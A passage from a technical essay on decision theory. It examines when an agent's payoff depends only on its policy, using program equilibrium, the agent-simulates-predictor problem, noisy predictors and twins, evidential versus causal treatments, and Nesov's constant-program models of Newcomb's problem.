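The condition has to hold for every program that might be the agent, not just those encountered so far. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two vaccines. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. Some people have a gene that would make them ill for only a day after vaccine B, but by coincidence none of them has taken it. The outcomes so far therefore fit a function of the choice alone, even though the outcome also depends on the gene.

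### Prime numbers and the price of thinking

Suppose the agent gets a dollar only if its source code is a prime number. A computer stores a program's text as a string of bits, which can be read as a binary number. Adding a comment changes the number without changing what the program does. Roughly one in 700 numbers that are 1,000 bits long is prime, so a programmer trying different comments would soon find a prime version of agent_1, the program that always returns "one box". A version that ends with a space is never prime, because the code for a space is even, which makes the whole number even. The two versions have the same policy, but only one earns the dollar, so this world has no W.

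As a more serious example, suppose a world pays $10 for the right answer and charges $1 for each second the agent spends computing it. A program that answers correctly in one second earns $9, and one that takes six seconds to reach the same answer earns $4. Real computers always use some time, memory and electricity, so almost every physical world depends a little on the agent's code, though often too little to matter.

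We can sometimes keep W as a function of the policy by counting more things as behaviour. If "the right answer after one second" and "the right answer after six seconds" are different outputs, the two programs have different policies and W can give them different payoffs. We can treat memory use and heat the same way. But if the world responded to every detail of the computation, the policy would have to include the entire computation, and there would no longer be any distinction between a policy and a program.

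A strict deadline is easier to handle than a penalty for computing time. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* summarises bounded optimality, a definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that uses such a deadline. Each program runs on a particular machine and gets a fixed amount of time per step, such as 0.01 seconds. If it hasn't answered by then, the machine takes a default action. A slow program therefore acts differently from a fast one, and this difference is part of the combined policy of program and machine. The deadline reduces the number of policies available to the agent, but the world is still a function W of the policy.

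### Players that read each other's code

Sometimes the world contains other programs that read the agent's code and respond to it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the study of such cases open-source game theory. They point out that institutions can be in this position too, since one company can read another's bylaws.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two programs get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each program receives the other's source code as its input. Here are two possible players, where `source(f)` stands for the text of the program f:

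```
def clique(opponent):
    return "cooperate" if opponent == source(clique) else "defect"

def mimic(opponent):
    return "cooperate" if opponent == source(clique) else "defect"
```

`clique` and `mimic` both cooperate if the opponent's text is exactly the text of `clique`, and defect otherwise, so they have the same policy. When `clique` plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate and each gets $2. When `mimic` plays against `clique`, `mimic` cooperates, but `clique` defects because `mimic`'s text begins with a different name, so `mimic` gets nothing. In a world where the other player is `clique`, the agent's payoff therefore isn't a function of its policy.

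If both people submit `clique`, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets $2. Neither can gain by switching to another program, because `clique` would then defect and whoever switched would get at most $1. This is a program equilibrium, which Critch and colleagues describe as an equilibrium between the agents' designers. It is fragile, since an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect.

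A player could avoid this fragility by running its opponent's program to see what it would do. But if both players do this, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. Comparing texts is quick by contrast. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of open-source programs in which many entrants used a cruder test. They cooperated with any program that contained a certain string meaning "I will cooperate with you", and defected against the rest. The string guarantees nothing, because a defector can include it too. Filan doubts that the strategy makes sense, but he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a player that can't do much computation on its opponent's code.

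### Agent simulates predictor

In these examples, the world responds to features of the code that have little to do with the agent's decision. Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor tries only to predict the agent's decision, but the outcome still depends on the agent's code. Vladimir Slepnev stated it precisely in 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor".

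The predictor in this problem is weaker than the agent and can't run it in full, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent uses UDT and simulates the predictor from start to finish, so it learns the forecast before it chooses. Because the agent has already calculated the forecast, it holds the forecast fixed whichever choice it considers. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. Although the predictor can't follow the simulation, it can follow this argument, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000.

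A weaker agent could have won the million, because it couldn't have calculated the predictor's forecast. Cheaper computation can hurt an agent for the same reason. If the simulation cost more than the $1,000 the agent could gain, the agent wouldn't run it, and the predictor could count on that.

To see that no W exists here, it helps to spell out what the predictor does. Suppose it searches through all proofs up to some fixed length, in a formal theory that proves only true statements, for a proof that the agent takes one box. It fills the opaque box if it finds such a proof and leaves the box empty if it doesn't. Let the search be long enough to deal with agent_1. Now consider another agent:

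```
def agent_3(x):
    if predictor(source(agent_3)) == "full":
        return "two boxes"
    return "one box"
```

(The second line is legitimate because a program can obtain its own source code by a standard trick.) Suppose the predictor filled the opaque box for agent_3. It would then have found a proof that agent_3 takes one box, and since the theory proves only truths, agent_3 would take one box. But the code makes agent_3 take both boxes whenever the predictor fills the opaque one. So the predictor must leave the box empty, and agent_3 takes only that box. The program finishes because the predictor's search is finite and never runs agent_3.

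| Agent | Output on every input | Does the predictor find a proof? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent_1 | One box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| agent_3 | One box | No | $0 |

The two agents have the same policy, so no function of the policy can give both payoffs. The program agent_3 is perverse, but a sensible one will also find the box empty if it settles on one box only after a calculation too long for the predictor to check.

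A better predictor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a deterministic predictor always reaches a forecast and is right about two simple agents, one that always returns "one box" and one that always returns "two boxes". We can then build an agent that runs this predictor on itself and does the opposite of the forecast. If it takes one box, it gets $0 where the simple one-boxer gets $1,000,000. If it takes both, it gets $1,001,000 where the simple two-boxer gets $1,000. Either way, two agents with the same policy get different payoffs. Such a predictor can therefore respond to policy alone only if the agents it faces can't run it and do the opposite of its forecast. The earlier Newcomb program, in which the predictor runs S, avoids the contradiction because it would never finish if given an agent that tried to run the predictor.

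It also matters what each side can trust. Suppose one side reasons from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and the other from ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. ZFC is stronger and proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then tries $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in turn, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

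In the first case, the agent runs a limited search for proofs in ZFC, and the predictor searches every proof in Peano arithmetic. The agent can't reproduce the predictor's search, but it can prove that the forecast will match its choice. It therefore finds no proof that an action leads to $1,001,000, but it does find a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

Now suppose the two are swapped, so that the predictor reasons in ZFC and the agent in Peano arithmetic. The predictor's search is limited, so the agent can check the forecast directly, but it can't prove in Peano arithmetic that ZFC is sound. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If the forecast is two-boxing, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this in advance, so it leaves the opaque box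 empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which is based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, presents another variant of this contest between a side with stronger axioms and a side with greater deductive power.

The losing agent may be right to take both boxes, because its axioms give it no reason to believe that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. It is still worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would earn $0 and never proves that it would earn $1 million.

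*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a bargaining game with the same structure. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human. The human doesn't know much about UDT but has heard that it predicts people very well, so she writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does, so it gets only $1 despite being the better predictor, while she gets $9. Writing 1 would clearly be correct against a rock with a 9 painted on it, because the rock shows 9 to everybody, but the human writes 9 only because she knows the agent can predict it.

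An agent might avoid these losses by deciding early. Even a slow predictor can follow the first few steps of the agent's deliberation. If the agent commits to taking one box in those steps and never runs the simulation, the predictor can verify its choice and fill the box. But the agent has to realise, before it thinks further, that doing so would lead to a loss. It could perhaps learn this by practising on smaller problems of the same kind.

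### Which problems are fair?

Every decision theory does badly in some world, since somebody could always punish the agents that use it. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that rewards agents for always choosing the first option in alphabetical order. Such agents would do very well, but he doesn't think this shows that choosing alphabetically is rational. He wants to exclude such problems but keep Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists have said rewards irrationality in much the same way.

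Yudkowsky's answer is the class of decision-determined problems, in which the outcome may depend on the agent only through what it chooses in decisions that it does face at some point. Newcomb's problem qualifies, since both the forecast and the payoff depend only on the agent's choice. Somebody who takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the dictionary gets the million like any other one-boxer, so a two-boxer can't complain that the predictor penalises people for being rational. Yudkowsky says that on these problems no agent can systematically do better than one that works out the expected utility of each type of decision and chooses the best.

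That agent is close to one that maximises W, but extensional dependence is a somewhat wider condition than Yudkowsky's. Read strictly, his definition excludes Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the outcome can depend on a decision the agent never faces, but W can express such cases. Yudkowsky also notes that Nozick's original problem isn't decision-determined, because Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. W can express that rule too if policies include probabilities, because an agent that tosses a coin then has a different policy from one that always takes one box.

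Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that all problems of this sort are arbitrary. We make decisions to bring about good results through our actions, so a world that responds to our decision-making in any other way seems as arbitrary as one that rewards people for believing that the sky is green. He replies with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue the hitchhiker and expects $100 in return. The driver cares only about whether he will get his money, not about how the hitchhiker thinks. Nobody designed this situation to reward irrationality, and it arises whenever people try to predict each other.

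This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but Yudkowsky admits that a real hitchhiker's problem is not purely decision-determined. How people reason may affect how easily they blush, and some people sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. A real driver responds to these things as well as to what the hitchhiker would do, apart from any random noise in his judgement.

The prime-number example comes from a disagreement over constant world programs. A critic of Slepnev's approach proposed that the decision theory should take the world program and produce a strategy, and that only the strategy should then go into the world program, as in W. The critic argued that letting the world respond to the decision theory itself confuses the answer to a problem with the procedure for finding it, and that it also allows "stupid problems" such as the prime-number case, which the critic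 didn't consider a decision problem.

Slepnev answered that the world program shouldn't receive anything. The agent lives in the world, so the world program already contains it, just as a human mind runs in the same universe that it is trying to control. (Vladimir Nesov argued further that finding the right dependence on the agent is the task UDT was meant to perform.)

The critic's objection about prime numbers is reasonable. An agent with fixed code gets the same amount whatever it does, so a decision theory loses nothing by ignoring the case. But the agent-simulates-predictor problem is harder to dismiss, because the predictor is trying to respond to the agent's choice, and an agent that takes one box in a way the predictor can verify gets a million dollars.

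Slepnev himself suggested defining a class of fair world programs and trying to solve only those. One contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* offers three such classes, which are all basically equivalent:

- games for a single player, written out as trees of moves;
- programs that can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that knows whether any given program will ever stop;
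- formulas in provability logic, which describes what formal theories can prove about themselves.

The agent-simulates-predictor problem doesn't fit into any of them. The same contributor agrees that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit, but has never managed to define a fair class of ordinary programs without oracles.

Another contributor thinks the problem looks fair if it is one of a long series. Suppose the predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do. Suppose also that it has enough computing power to work out what happened in all the earlier rounds. If the agent keeps following a certain policy, the predictor will eventually learn this, whatever the agent's code looks like, and only the policy will then matter. This is a promising way to recover W, but only in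 the long run. Two agents with the same policy may still get very different results in the early rounds, before the predictor has learned much, and an agent that used its extra computing power to defy every forecast would never become predictable.

A more practical approach is to set fairness aside and look for the decision theory that does best on the problems agents will really face. If one theory handled the "agent simulates predictor" problem well and another handled everything else, an agent could identify the type of problem and use the appropriate theory. But switching between theories makes the agent's program more complicated than either theory alone, so it would help in "agent simulates predictor" only if the predictor could still verify the result.

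### Choosing a program

V(S) is defined even when the world depends on the agent's code and not only on its behaviour, so one can look for a program that maximises V instead of a policy that maximises W. Orseau and Ring develop this idea in stages.

They begin with Russell's bounded optimality, in which the best agent is the program with the highest score among those that keep within a given number of computation steps per turn and a given amount of memory. The program may also rewrite itself. Next, they store the program inside the environment, which can then read and change it. Finally, they have the environment run the program too, so the agent no longer has its own computer. The environment now determines how much computation the agent gets, so a separate time limit is unnecessary. The only remaining limit is that the initial program may have at most l bits.

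Orseau and Ring call their programs policies, but they mean code. Write S1 for the initial program and St for what the agent's part of the environment contains at step t. The value of everything up to step t − 1 is

V(S1 … S(t−1)) = Σ ρ(St given S1 … S(t−1)) × [γt × u(S1 … St) + V(S1 … St)],

summed over every possible St. Here ρ gives the probability that the environment produces St next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γt is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the S1 with the largest V(S1). The formula has no separate actions or observations, because the environment and the program can simply read and write the same memory.

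One example is a world like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, part of which forms a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 once something destroys it. A glider, a small moving pattern, could do this by hitting the heart from outside. The best program is the starting arrangement of the square that keeps the heart intact longest on average.

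This approach handles every case in which W fails. Maximising V means choosing a prime source code if the world rewards primes, and a fast program if it penalises running time. It ranks `clique` above `mimic`, and agent_1 above agent_3. It does not require logical counterfactuals, because two different programs are two different ways for the world to start. Orseau and Ring observe that an embedded agent runs into self-reference when it tries to calculate the consequences of its own actions. They avoid this by calculating the value of every program from outside and selecting the best.

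The search is enormous, because there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long. No program is best everywhere, because for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. The agent could not increase its reward there by behaving differently, but a program with different code and exactly the same behaviour would get a reward of 1.

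A theory of how an agent should decide faces a more basic difficulty. According to Orseau and Ring, "genuine choice" belongs only to processes, such as programmers, that determine the initial program before it starts interacting with the world. They add that programmers are also part of the environment. An agent already running has particular code S, and V(S) is a single number. If V(T) is higher for another program T, a programmer has a good reason to write T, but that doesn't determine what S should return. S may be able to turn itself into T, but this is too late if a predictor has already read S and filled or emptied the box.

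The agent S could instead search for the best program T and return whatever T would return. This works in a world that depends on the agent extensionally, because S then has the same policy as T, so V(S) = V(T). In agent simulates predictor, the best program is a simple one-boxer like agent_1. An agent that searched through billions of programs to find agent_1 and then copied its answer might be much too complicated for the predictor to verify. In that case, the agent would take one box and find it empty.

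## Noisy, partial and statistical dependence on the agent

In "agent simulates predictor", the outcome depends on what the predictor can prove about the agent's code. Most real predictors instead guess from partial evidence and are sometimes wrong. A function of the policy can represent some of these imperfect links exactly, but it can represent others only as an average over many agents. That average may favour a choice that would leave every one of those agents poorer.

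### Random errors

Suppose Newcomb's predictor works out the agent's choice correctly but then reports the opposite with probability 1 − q. Its accuracy is q whatever the agent's code, so the world still depends on the agent only through its policy. W looks up "boxes" as before and then flips the forecast with probability 1 − q.

A one-boxer gets the million when the forecast is right, which is worth 1,000,000q on average. A two-boxer always gets $1,000 and also gets the million when the forecast is wrong. One-boxing is therefore better when

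1,000,000q > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q),

which simplifies to 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005. At 75% accuracy, as Cooper and colleagues calculate, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the same threshold, stated as an error rate below 49.95%. It concludes that problems like Newcomb's are fairly common, because a predictor barely better than chance is enough when the stakes are high. For example, employers predict whether employees will be trustworthy, and spouses predict whether their partners will be faithful. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would need an accuracy above 75%.

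This calculation assumes that the predictor's errors are unrelated to anything else about the agent. A predictor could also be 75% accurate because it is always right about three quarters of agents and always wrong about the rest. An agent in the second group would find the box empty if it one-boxed and full if it two-boxed. If some feature of the code determines which group an agent belongs to, two agents with the same policy can get different outcomes, and neither can work out what to do from the overall accuracy alone.

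### An imperfect twin

Updateless decision theory can handle a near-copy of the agent in the same way, as long as the problem specifies how the copy's behaviour is linked to the agent's. For example, an agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that makes the same move with probability r and the opposite move otherwise. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0.

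If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 with probability r and otherwise 0. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability r and otherwise 5. Cooperating is better when

3r > r + 5(1 − r),

so when 7r > 5, or r > 5/7, which is about 71%.

It isn't enough to say that the twin is "71% similar", because the threshold depends on what the twin does when it isn't copying the agent:

| When not copying, the twin | Cooperating is better if the twin copies with probability above |
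|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 5/7 |
| Always cooperates | 1/2 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 3/7 |
| Always defects | 1/3 |

The problem must also cover agents that randomise. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p, and r is 0.75. If the twin matches the agent's actual move with probability r, always cooperating is best and earns 2.25 on average. But the twin might instead make its own random choice, cooperating with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p). The agent's expected payoff is then 2 + 0.75p − 0.5p², which is highest, at about 2.28, when the agent cooperates three quarters of the time.

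### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues write such links as explicit functions. They call each part of the world that depends on the agent a dependant. Dependant j has the policy F_j(π), where π is the agent's policy and F_j is a given dependence function. For an exact copy of the agent, F_j(π) is simply π. At each step, one of the dependants samples an action from its policy, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. Because the functions fix every dependant's policy, the expected utility is a function of π. This gives a policy-parametrised world whose dependence functions are listed separately from the rest of the program.

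Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that prevents her from forming memories, wakes twice, and makes the choice each time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If she cooperates with probability p, and Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) on each awakening, Dorothea's expected payoff is

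2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

In the first version, Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive, with F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. F rises from 1/6 when Dorothea never cooperates to 5/6 when she always does. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which has an expected payoff of about 2.19, compared with about 2.08 for either always cooperating or always defecting.

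### When causal decision theory agrees

To test whether a causal decision theorist could endorse this policy, Cooper and colleagues first try to replace the other dependants with exact copies, the case Taylor's theorem covers. Theodora behaves exactly as if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, found the majority choice, and followed it with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should think she is simulated with probability 6/7. Given that belief, a causal decision theorist who expects to cooperate 88% of the time has no reason to change. But she also has no reason to change if she expects never to cooperate, or to cooperate about 36% of the time. Cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst possible policy and earns about 1.68.

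Exact replacement by simulations is possible only if F is a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients. A twin who cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) can't be replaced this way. She never cooperates when p = 0, so a set of simulations that all defect must lead her to defect. She always cooperates when p = 1/2, but any finite set of simulations then has some chance of all defecting, which would lead her to defect.

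Causal decision theory can still agree with the best policy in such cases if F is differentiable (roughly, smooth). Dorothea's beliefs only need to be correct about the effects of small changes to the policy she expects to follow. In a second version of the problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with this same probability, so F(p) is its square root. The best policy is to try to cooperate every time. If Dorothea expects to do this, she can assign probability 1/3 to being herself, where cooperating loses 1.6, and 2/3 to being Theodora on one of her awakenings, where it gains 1.2. The expected gain from cooperating is then 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27.

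In the general theorem, as in the one for exact copies, the policies that pass this causal test are those that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum. These always include the best policy but may include bad ones. When F is continuous but not differentiable, Cooper and colleagues prove only that a series of ever better simulation models has acceptable policies that approach the best one.

Dorothea has to accept that she might be Theodora, or something inside Theodora's reasoning, even if the twins can see that their shoes are different colours. If she considers only beings that observe exactly what she does, causal decision theory can lead her to reject the best policy.

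The method can fail when F has a jump. In some such problems, no reasonable beliefs about who one is will make causal decision theory accept the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable here if they give some probability to being each exact copy that may exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, made up here as an illustration, an agent with the best policy prefers to depart from it. Two inspectors examine the agent separately, and each approves only if the agent is certain to one-box. The million is removed only if both disapprove. Being certain to one-box is the best policy, since any other policy loses the million. But an agent with this policy reasons that if it is the real agent, taking both boxes would gain $1,000, and if it is a simulation in one inspector's mind, taking both would do no harm, because the other inspector would still approve.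 So it prefers two boxes. If each inspector's chance of disapproving instead rose smoothly from zero with the agent's chance of two-boxing, the chance of both disapproving would be tiny for an agent that almost always one-boxed, and a slight chance of two-boxing would be worthwhile in advance as well.

The method can also fail when the agent and its simulation can't randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent that can pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't choose, or in a random box if the simulation chooses neither. When the two can toss separate coins, the agent should buy a box at random, for an average profit of $0.50. When their choices always match, any box the agent buys is empty, so it should buy neither. But an agent that expects to buy neither thinks each box has an even chance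 of holding $3, so a causal decision theorist would buy one.

These failures come from causal decision theory, not from W. In both cases the outcome is a well-defined function of the policy, and an agent that maximises that function chooses correctly.

### A trait that goes with the choice

The dependence functions do not specify why the dependant behaves as it does. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that forecasts the agent's choice from the agent's genes. At any time after birth, a causal decision theorist would see no point in committing to one-box, but someone who imagined choosing the genes before birth would choose ones that lead to one-boxing. They avoid the question by defining the ex ante optimal policy evidentially, so that choosing a policy counts as evidence about everything correlated with it.

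An example shows what this definition assumes. Suppose the predictor ignores what a program does and puts the million in the opaque box only if the program's source code is short. Among the programs that play the game, 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers are short.

| | Short code | Long code | Average over programs with this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 |
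| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000 |

One-boxing earns far more on average, yet for code of any fixed length, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. A predictor with random errors and 90% accuracy would produce exactly the same averages. W is therefore the same for the two worlds, even though any given program would do better on average by one-boxing when the errors are random, and no program would when the predictor measures length.

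Because programs with the same policy can get different outcomes, this world is not extensional and has no exact W. The averages define a substitute,

W(π) = Σ P(S given π) × V(S),

summed over the programs S that compute π. Here V(S) is the outcome for program S, and P(S given π) is the probability of S among programs with that policy. This substitute depends on the set of programs. If half of the one-boxers and half of the two-boxers were short, W would be $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, even though the predictor followed the same rule.

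The substitute also treats Newcomb's problem evidentially, because changing π changes the probability that the code is short. An alternative is to hold that probability fixed while varying π. If the original set has equal numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers, half of its programs are short, and the expected payoffs are again $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Both versions are functions of the policy. The person writing W has to choose between them by deciding whether the agent's choice should count as evidence about its code, which is where evidential and causal decision theory disagree.

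Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about Leonard Savage's decision theory, which takes as given a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. The theory works with either evidential or causal probabilities, so someone has to specify which to use.

Statistics on an agent's actions and observations don't determine where the uncertainty lies. In one paper's model, a hidden state, fixed before the agent acts, can influence both the agent's actions and its observations. The paper shows that one can move all the uncertainty out of the hidden state and into later chance events without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and observations. Evidential decision theory gives the same advice before and after the move, but causal decision theory may not. In the code example, the uncertainty would then come from random errors by the predictor instead of from the program's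 length. The paper describes how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and later chance events as an open question.

If an agent can read its own code and sees that it is short, even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because two-boxers are richer among short programs. Dai's UDT agent has access to its source code from the start, so it would presumably hold the length fixed when comparing outputs and take both boxes as well. An agent that maximised the averaged W would take one box. The simplification therefore recommends a worse action than the theory it simplifies, since a programmer free to choose any program would write a short two-boxer.

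The toxoplasmosis problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory that Everitt and colleagues present, has the same structure. A parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Half of all people have it, and 80% of infected people would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting is worth 1 and the illness is worth −10. Under evidential decision theory, petting is worth −7 and not petting −2, because petting is evidence of infection. Under causal decision theory, the chance of infection is one half either way, so petting is worth −4 and not petting −5. Everitt and colleagues think that the winning choices are to pet the kitten and to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and that neither theory recommends both. An averaged W would give the evidential answer about the kitten, as it does with code length.

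### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

When an agent makes several decisions, an evidential theory has to specify which of them count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural answers. In both, the agent has a model μ that assigns probabilities to hidden states, its own actions and its observations. Every available action must have nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on taking it.

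In sequential action-evidential decision theory, the agent predicts the next observation e from the history so far and its next action a, using μ(e given history, a). In sequential policy-evidential decision theory, the agent also conditions on following policy π for the rest of its life, using μ(e given history, a, π), so being the kind of agent that follows π also counts as evidence. Causal decision theory has only one sequential form, because setting a future action from outside provides no evidence about anything earlier.

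The two evidential theories disagree in a longer version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it skips the doctor, it may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets. It takes this plan alone as evidence that it is healthy, though it may never carry the plan out, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

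Their version of Newcomb's problem with an optional look inside the opaque box shows how conditioning on a policy differs from choosing one in advance. With a predictor that errs 1% of the time, the values at the start are:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
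| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

On the policy-evidential measure, looking and then taking one box is as good as any other policy. But the theory also requires each action to be the best one at the time the agent takes it. The agent knows that if it saw the million, it would take both boxes for the extra $1,000, so it refuses to look. An agent that maximises W once, before any observation, can look without changing its plan. Everitt and colleagues count this as winning, because they think an agent should be indifferent about looking and then take one box, but none of their three theories produces this behaviour.

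An averaged W is therefore close to the policy-evidential value at the start, without the later reconsideration. They differ because, in this model, the only evidence that the agent follows π is that its actual history is consistent with π. A history with no kitten is consistent both with petting kittens and with leaving them alone, so responses to inputs that never arrive provide less evidence than they would if a predictor read them from a table.

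### The weird random Newcomb problem

*Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a post from a research project on commitments, describes a case in which different outputs seem best for a program and for its programmer. Omega draws a program at random from a huge but finite set, runs it, and puts the million in the opaque box if the program takes one box. The player, also a program from the set, then chooses between the boxes. In a simpler version that the post's author suggests in the comments, the program that Omega runs always receives the input "same", while the player receives "same" if Omega drew that very program and "different" otherwise. Only the player's winnings count.

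Let α be the share of the N programs that take one box on the input "same". The opaque box is full with probability α. A player that always takes both boxes therefore expects

1,000,000α + 1,000.

Taking one box on "same" lowers this by 1,000/N, because it gives up $1,000 whenever Omega has drawn the player's program. The programmer should therefore write a program that always takes both boxes. One commenter checks this with a set of two programs, one that takes one box on "same" and both on "different", and another that always takes both. As the player, the first wins $500,500 on average and the second wins $501,000.

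When the player receives "same", Omega has run the same code on the same input, so taking one box seems to yield $1,000,000 and taking both $1,000. The author contrasts three arguments that usually lead to the same choice. The first is that the player should do whatever it should have committed to in advance, which here means taking both boxes. The second is that the player should choose the output of its decision function everywhere the function runs, which means taking one. The third is that the player should treat itself as possibly the program Omega is running, which also means taking one, since that program always receives "same" and the player hardly ever does. The author considers the first argument closest to UDT, and finds its conclusion harder to accept here than in any other problem.

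One commenter doesn't think this is strange. Omega draws a program at random and predicts nothing, so the player's choice is unrelated to the contents of the box until one conditions on "same". Conditioning turns Omega into a perfect predictor, which changes the problem and therefore the answer. The commenter adds that every program in the set has an "evil twin" that does the opposite and is just as likely to be drawn, so the player's influence on the box cancels out.

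Much of this dispute is about whether α depends on the player's choice. A programmer's choice of which program to submit doesn't change the N programs Omega draws from, so α stays fixed and taking both boxes is better. If we instead suppose that one particular program in the set had a different output, taking one box raises α by 1/N, which is worth 1,000,000/N and outweighs the 1,000/N it costs. If the set also contains a program that would always do the opposite of this one, α stays fixed and taking both boxes is better by 1,000/N.

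Another commenter replies that UDT1.1 already solves the problem because it chooses its whole policy in advance. The author answers that this restates the argument from advance commitment. The commenter's reply also skips a step in Dai's original theory. Dai's world program would include the player's own code among the programs Omega might draw, so the mathematical intuition must determine whether supposing a different output changes α.

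With so many programs, the expected difference in money is extremely small, so other commenters doubt that the problem matters. But the same disagreement arises in the two-program version, where the difference is $500. A more substantial objection is that the answer depends on what the program values. A program that cared equally about every possible player's winnings should take one box, because it would then fill the box for whichever player Omega paired it with. The author rules this out by stipulating that only the actual player's money counts.

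The programmer's answer seems correct for the programmer, who can't change what the other programs do. For the program that receives "same", the correct answer depends on what else would be different if it took one box. Under a W that takes α as given, nothing in Omega's set would be different, so taking both boxes is better.

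## Hidden dependence and the question of who supplies the function

In the weird random Newcomb problem, a program's right choice depended on what else would be different if it gave another output. A policy-parametrised world W already contains an answer, because whoever wrote W had to settle the question. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argued that the agent should work out the answer itself. He thought a problem statement should contain only the agent's program and the world's program, and that giving the agent a ready-made function that takes its choice as input can do harm.

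### Three programs for one problem

Nesov's agent is a constant program, `agent()`, which returns 1 for taking the opaque box alone or 2 for taking both. His first model of Newcomb's problem, borrowed from Slepnev, calls it twice:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The two calls to `agent()` in `world()` are not a parameter of the program, because `agent()` always returns the same number. If one pasted its code in place of both calls, no single element of `world()` would be identifiable as the thing the agent controls.

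In the second model, the predictor runs a different program:

```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

By stipulation, `agent2()` returns the same number as `agent()`, but the two programs needn't otherwise be similar. Anyone who searches `world2()` for the agent's name or code will find only the second link.

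The third model gives the agent an explicit function of its action:

```
def world3(action):
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

An agent that maximises over `action` while holding `agent2()` fixed treats the problem as a causal decision theorist does. Whatever `agent2()` returns, `world3(2)` pays $1,000 more than `world3(1)`, so the agent takes both boxes. Since `agent2()` also returns 2, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

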